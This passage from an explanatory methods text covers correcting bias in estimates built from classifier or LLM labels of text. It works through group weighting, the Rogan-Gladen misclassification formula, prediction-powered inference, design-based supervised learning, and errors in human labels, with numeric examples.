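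Having very few texts from a group is almost as bad. If only 10 of 1,000 texts come from B, each has a weight of 20, and one writer changing sides moves the estimate by 2 percentage points. The margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 3 when B has 100 texts.

When the target population is posts instead of people, census figures can't supply the weights, but an analyst who has estimated a search's recall for each group can weight each post by one divided by its group's recall. In the earlier example, the search found 600 of A's 1,000 relevant posts and 300 of B's 1,000. The weights are therefore 1.67 for A and 3.33 for B, and they raise estimated support from 50% to the true 55%. However, the audit in that example only narrowed B's recall to between about 21% and 41%. Even if the figure for A is exact, the corrected estimate could be anywhere from 58% at the low end of that range to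 53% at the high end.

Weighting an estimate is different from rebalancing the text used to train a language model. In experiments by Görge and colleagues, such rebalancing did not reliably reduce bias.

### Solving for the true rate

Weighting does nothing about wrong labels. In the abuse example, 10% of the texts in each group are abusive, but the labels put the rate at 12.5% for A and 21.5% for B. The label "abusive" goes to abusive texts that annotators recognise and to harmless texts that they misread, so:

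measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Medical researchers have used such corrections to estimate the prevalence of COVID-19 from imperfect tests.

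Recall is 80% in both groups, and the false positive rate is 5% for A and 15% for B. The formula gives (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 10% for A and (21.5 − 15) / (80 − 15) = 10% for B, so the false gap disappears. An analyst who knows only the error rates for the dataset as a whole would instead use a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 7% for both groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
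| Measured rate | 12.5% | 21.5% | 9 points |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 7.5% | 19.9% | 12.3 points |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 10% | 10% | None |

The pooled correction widens the false gap because it subtracts the same 7 points from both groups, which leaves the gap unchanged, and then divides both by 0.73. Dividing is right if the two groups have the same error rates, since equal errors shrink a real gap. Here the errors created the gap, so dividing magnifies it. The overall rate is still the correct 10%, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

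The formula is sensitive to small mistakes in the error rates. If the analyst put B's false positive rate at 13% instead of 15%, the corrected rate would be 12.7%, and at 17% it would be 7.1%. Using error rates from another corpus is therefore risky. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, note that Perspective, a toxicity classifier built for social media comments, performs much worse on news. A negative corrected rate is a warning that the error rates may not fit the group. For example, the pooled rates above would give a group with a measured rate of 6% a corrected rate of −1.4%.

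An analyst who needs both corrections should correct the labels within each group before weighting the groups. In the abuse example, weighting alone moves the overall rate further from the truth. After the label correction, both groups have a rate of 10%, so the weights make no difference.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, does not require recall or false positive rates. A classifier or language model labels the whole corpus, and people label a random subset. With 1 for abusive and 0 for harmless:

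estimate = average machine label in the corpus + average of (hand label − machine label) in the subset

Suppose a classifier makes the same errors as in the abuse example and labels 21.5% of B's texts abusive. In a random subset of 500 of these texts, the classifier labels 110 abusive (22%) and people label 52 abusive (10.4%). The average difference between the human and classifier labels is −11.6 points, so the corrected estimate is 21.5 − 11.6 = 9.9%.

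The estimate is right on average however bad the classifier is, provided the subset is random and the hand labels are correct. The classifier's quality affects only the precision:

standard error = √(variance of (hand label − machine label) / number of hand labels + variance of machine labels / number of texts in the corpus)

In a very large corpus, the second term is close to zero. PPI is then more precise than using the hand labels alone only if the differences vary less than the hand labels themselves. In group B they vary more, because the classifier mislabels 15.5% of the texts while only 10% are abusive. With 500 hand labels, the standard error is about 1.7 points with PPI and 1.3 points without it, so adding a million machine labels makes the estimate less precise.

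Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a tuning weight, λ:

estimate = average hand label in the subset + λ × (average machine label in the corpus − average machine label in the subset)

With λ = 1 the estimate is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the hand labels. For a very large corpus, the best value is the covariance of the hand and machine labels divided by the variance of the machine labels, which is about 0.35 in group B. The classifier flagged 22% of texts in the subset and 21.5% in the corpus, which suggests that abuse is slightly overrepresented in the subset. The tuned estimate is therefore 10.2%, below the hand-labelled rate of 10.4%.

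Standard errors for the two groups, with 500 hand labels in each and a very large corpus, are as follows:

| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Misclassification formula | 1.4 points | 2.5 points |
| PPI | 1.1 points | 1.7 points |
| Tuned PPI | 1.0 points | 1.2 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than the misclassification formula in large samples, and that for yes-or-no labels, no method using the same data can be more precise than the best-tuned version of PPI. The formula is still useful when an analyst has reliable error rates but no access to the hand-labelled texts.

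Tuned PPI helps less in group B, whose texts the classifier misclassifies more often. With tuned PPI, 500 hand labels give an estimate as precise as about 930 hand labels alone would in group A, but only about 645 in group B. To estimate both groups' rates with equal precision, the analyst would need about 720 hand labels from B for every 500 from A.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that tuning can do worse than using the hand labels alone in small samples, because the analyst has to estimate λ from the same few hand labels. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic had described tuning as essentially never worse. For normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation between hand and machine labels is above 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of hand labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.04 for 500. The thresholds for yes-or-no labels differ, but B's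 correlation of 0.47 would be far above 0.04. Using the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the estimate can also make the confidence interval too narrow. Analysts can avoid this by splitting the hand labels in two and using each half to choose λ for the other.

### Design-based supervised learning

Many studies need more than a rate, such as how abuse varies with a writer's age and party. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning (DSL) for regressions in which the label is the outcome. It has four steps:

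1. Select texts for hand labelling at random. The analyst sets each text's chance of selection, which can vary but must never be zero.
2. Train a model to predict the hand label from the machine label and other information about the text, such as its author's party. Divide the texts into parts so that no text helps to train the model that predicts its own label.
3. Calculate a corrected value for every text. For texts without a hand label, this is simply the prediction. For the others, it is prediction + (hand label − prediction) / chance of selection.
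4. Run the regression on the corrected values.

Suppose the model predicts 0.3 for an abusive text that has a 5% chance of selection. The text's value is 0.3 if the analyst doesn't select it and 0.3 + (1 − 0.3) / 0.05 = 14.3 if the analyst does. Over many such texts, the average is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 14.3 = 1, which is the correct label. DSL can therefore improve an estimate of how much abuse there is, but a platform can't use it to decide which posts to remove, because a value like 14.3 makes no sense for a single text.

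The chance of selection can vary between texts, so the analyst can hand-label a larger share of a small group. A simple random sample of 500 texts, by contrast, would contain only about 100 from a group that makes up 20% of the corpus. But the correction fails if people label only the texts that are difficult for a model, because every other text then has no chance of selection.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, machine labels were 90% accurate, but the regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested DSL on 18 real datasets, using models that are now very old. In a misinformation dataset, a language model labelled 78% of texts correctly, but the uncorrected estimate of each category's share was wrong by 9 percentage points on average. With 100 hand labels, DSL had almost no bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with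 5.0 for the hand labels alone. In a toxicity dataset, where the model was only 57% accurate, DSL barely improved on the hand labels (4.9 points compared with 5.0).

DSL requires the whole corpus to be available when the analyst selects texts for hand labelling. If new posts arrive later and people's language has changed, the old hand labels don't measure the errors on the new posts.

### Labels that predict something else

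Labelling errors can also distort estimates when researchers use the labels to explain another variable. Suppose abusive posts receive 10 likes on average and harmless posts receive 20, in both groups. Among every 1,000 texts from A, the 125 labelled abusive include 45 harmless ones, so they average 13.6 likes. Those labelled harmless average 19.8, so the difference appears to be 6.2 likes instead of 10. In B, where 135 of the 215 texts labelled abusive are harmless, the difference appears to be only 3.5. An analyst could conclude that abuse reduces likes nearly twice as much in A as in B, although the true reduction is the same.

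TeBlunthuis and colleagues found a similar problem in 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective matched the human labels for toxicity on 92% of comments, but it wrongly flagged comments more often when they mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. When the researchers used Perspective's labels as the outcome of a regression, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, but the human labels showed no such relationship. When they used toxicity as a predictor instead, Perspective's labels hid a relationship that the human labels showed.

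Labelling errors can exaggerate or reverse an estimated effect, though researchers sometimes assume they can only weaken it. That assumption holds for random errors in a linear regression with one predictor. With several predictors, or in a logistic regression, even random errors can exaggerate an effect, and systematic errors can bias it in any direction. In one simulation by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, systematic errors from a classifier with 74% accuracy reversed the sign of the effect.

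They compared four corrections in simulations with random and systematic errors, in both predictors and outcomes. A method that used only the classifier's overall error rates could not handle systematic errors, for the same reason that pooled rates fail in the abuse example. Only their own method, maximum likelihood adjustment, gave the right answer on average in every scenario. It uses the hand-labelled texts to estimate how the chance of each machine label depends on the true label and on the other variables in the regression. For a text without a hand label, it includes every possible true label, weighted by its probability. The method can still give the wrong answer if the analyst leaves out something that affects the errors, such as dialect.

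TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise researchers to start with hand labels and use only those if they are enough to answer the question. If not, researchers can use the same labels to test for systematic errors in a classifier's output and correct for them. They also recommend publishing both the corrected and the uncorrected results. In their review of 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used text classifiers, only one reported correcting for misclassification.

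### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared PPI and DSL on four datasets with labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both methods were more accurate on average than hand labels alone, and DSL was usually better than PPI. On a misinformation dataset, however, DSL did worse than hand labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 hand labels. Each regression in the study had five coefficients to estimate, which takes more labels than estimating a single rate.

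*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports a similar comparison using three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. One test estimated differences in hate speech between platforms from 2,974 comments, 300 of them hand-labelled. The typical error was 5.23 points with the hand labels alone. Depending on the model, ordinary, untuned PPI increased it to 5.67–6.25 points, while DSL reduced it to 4.81–4.86.

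Wang and Li also asked the models for the probability of each category. These probabilities distinguish a comment that is 55% likely to be hate speech from one that is 99% likely. Both get the same label, but the first is more likely to be mislabeled. Using the probabilities made PPI and DSL more accurate for all three models on all three datasets, by 3–21% for PPI and 1–4% for DSL.

The smallest error in the hate speech test, 3.26 points, came from Qwen3-32B's labels without correction. A correction removes bias but adds chance error from the hand-labelled subset, so it can increase the overall error when the bias is small. An analyst cannot tell from the machine labels alone whether the bias is small. On a dataset of news sentences, the same model's labels had a typical error of 12.27 points without correction and 11.51 after DSL. Chance error also explains why the corrections that Baumann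 and colleagues tested prevented false findings but missed many real ones.

Some analysts add hand labels until the confidence interval looks narrow enough. Ordinary 95% intervals are reliable only if the data did not influence when labelling stopped. Otherwise, they can miss the true value more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides intervals for averages, including rates, that remain valid whenever the analyst stops. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software packages that correct for labelling errors.

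### Errors in the hand labels

All these methods treat the hand labels as correct, so any bias in those labels carries over into their estimates. Suppose the people who label B's texts also misunderstand some of its slang and call 5% of its harmless texts abusive. Their labels would put abuse in B at 14.5% instead of 10%. As the number of hand labels grows, the misclassification formula, PPI and DSL would all converge to 14.5%. The false gap between A and B would fall from 9 points to 4.5, and more hand labels would not remove the remaining error.

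Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated this problem with two human coders who tended to make mistakes on the same difficult texts. Standard DSL gave badly biased estimates of a regression coefficient whose true value was 1, even when it used the coders' majority label. Its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value.

Their solution adds a second layer of correction. Coders label a random sample of the corpus, and an expert decides the right label for a random part of that sample. The expert's decisions correct the coders' labels, which in turn correct the machine labels. The expert can review a larger share of the texts the coders disagree on, but must also review some they agree on, because shared mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed.

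Chew and Williams tested this on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments. Coders labelled about 10% of the comments, and about a quarter of those also had an expert label. Standard DSL with the majority label was wrong by 0.33 on a coefficient of −1.42, while the two-layer method was wrong by less than 0.01 on average. The two-layer method's typical error was also about 15% lower than when they used the expert labels without the coders' labels. The "expert" labels and the coefficient treated as true both came from a separate panel of crowd workers, so the test shows that the method can recover that panel's judgement but doesn't show whether the judgement was right.

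The two-layer method carries over the expert's bias, just as DSL carries over the coders'. If the expert also misreads B's slang, the false gap remains.
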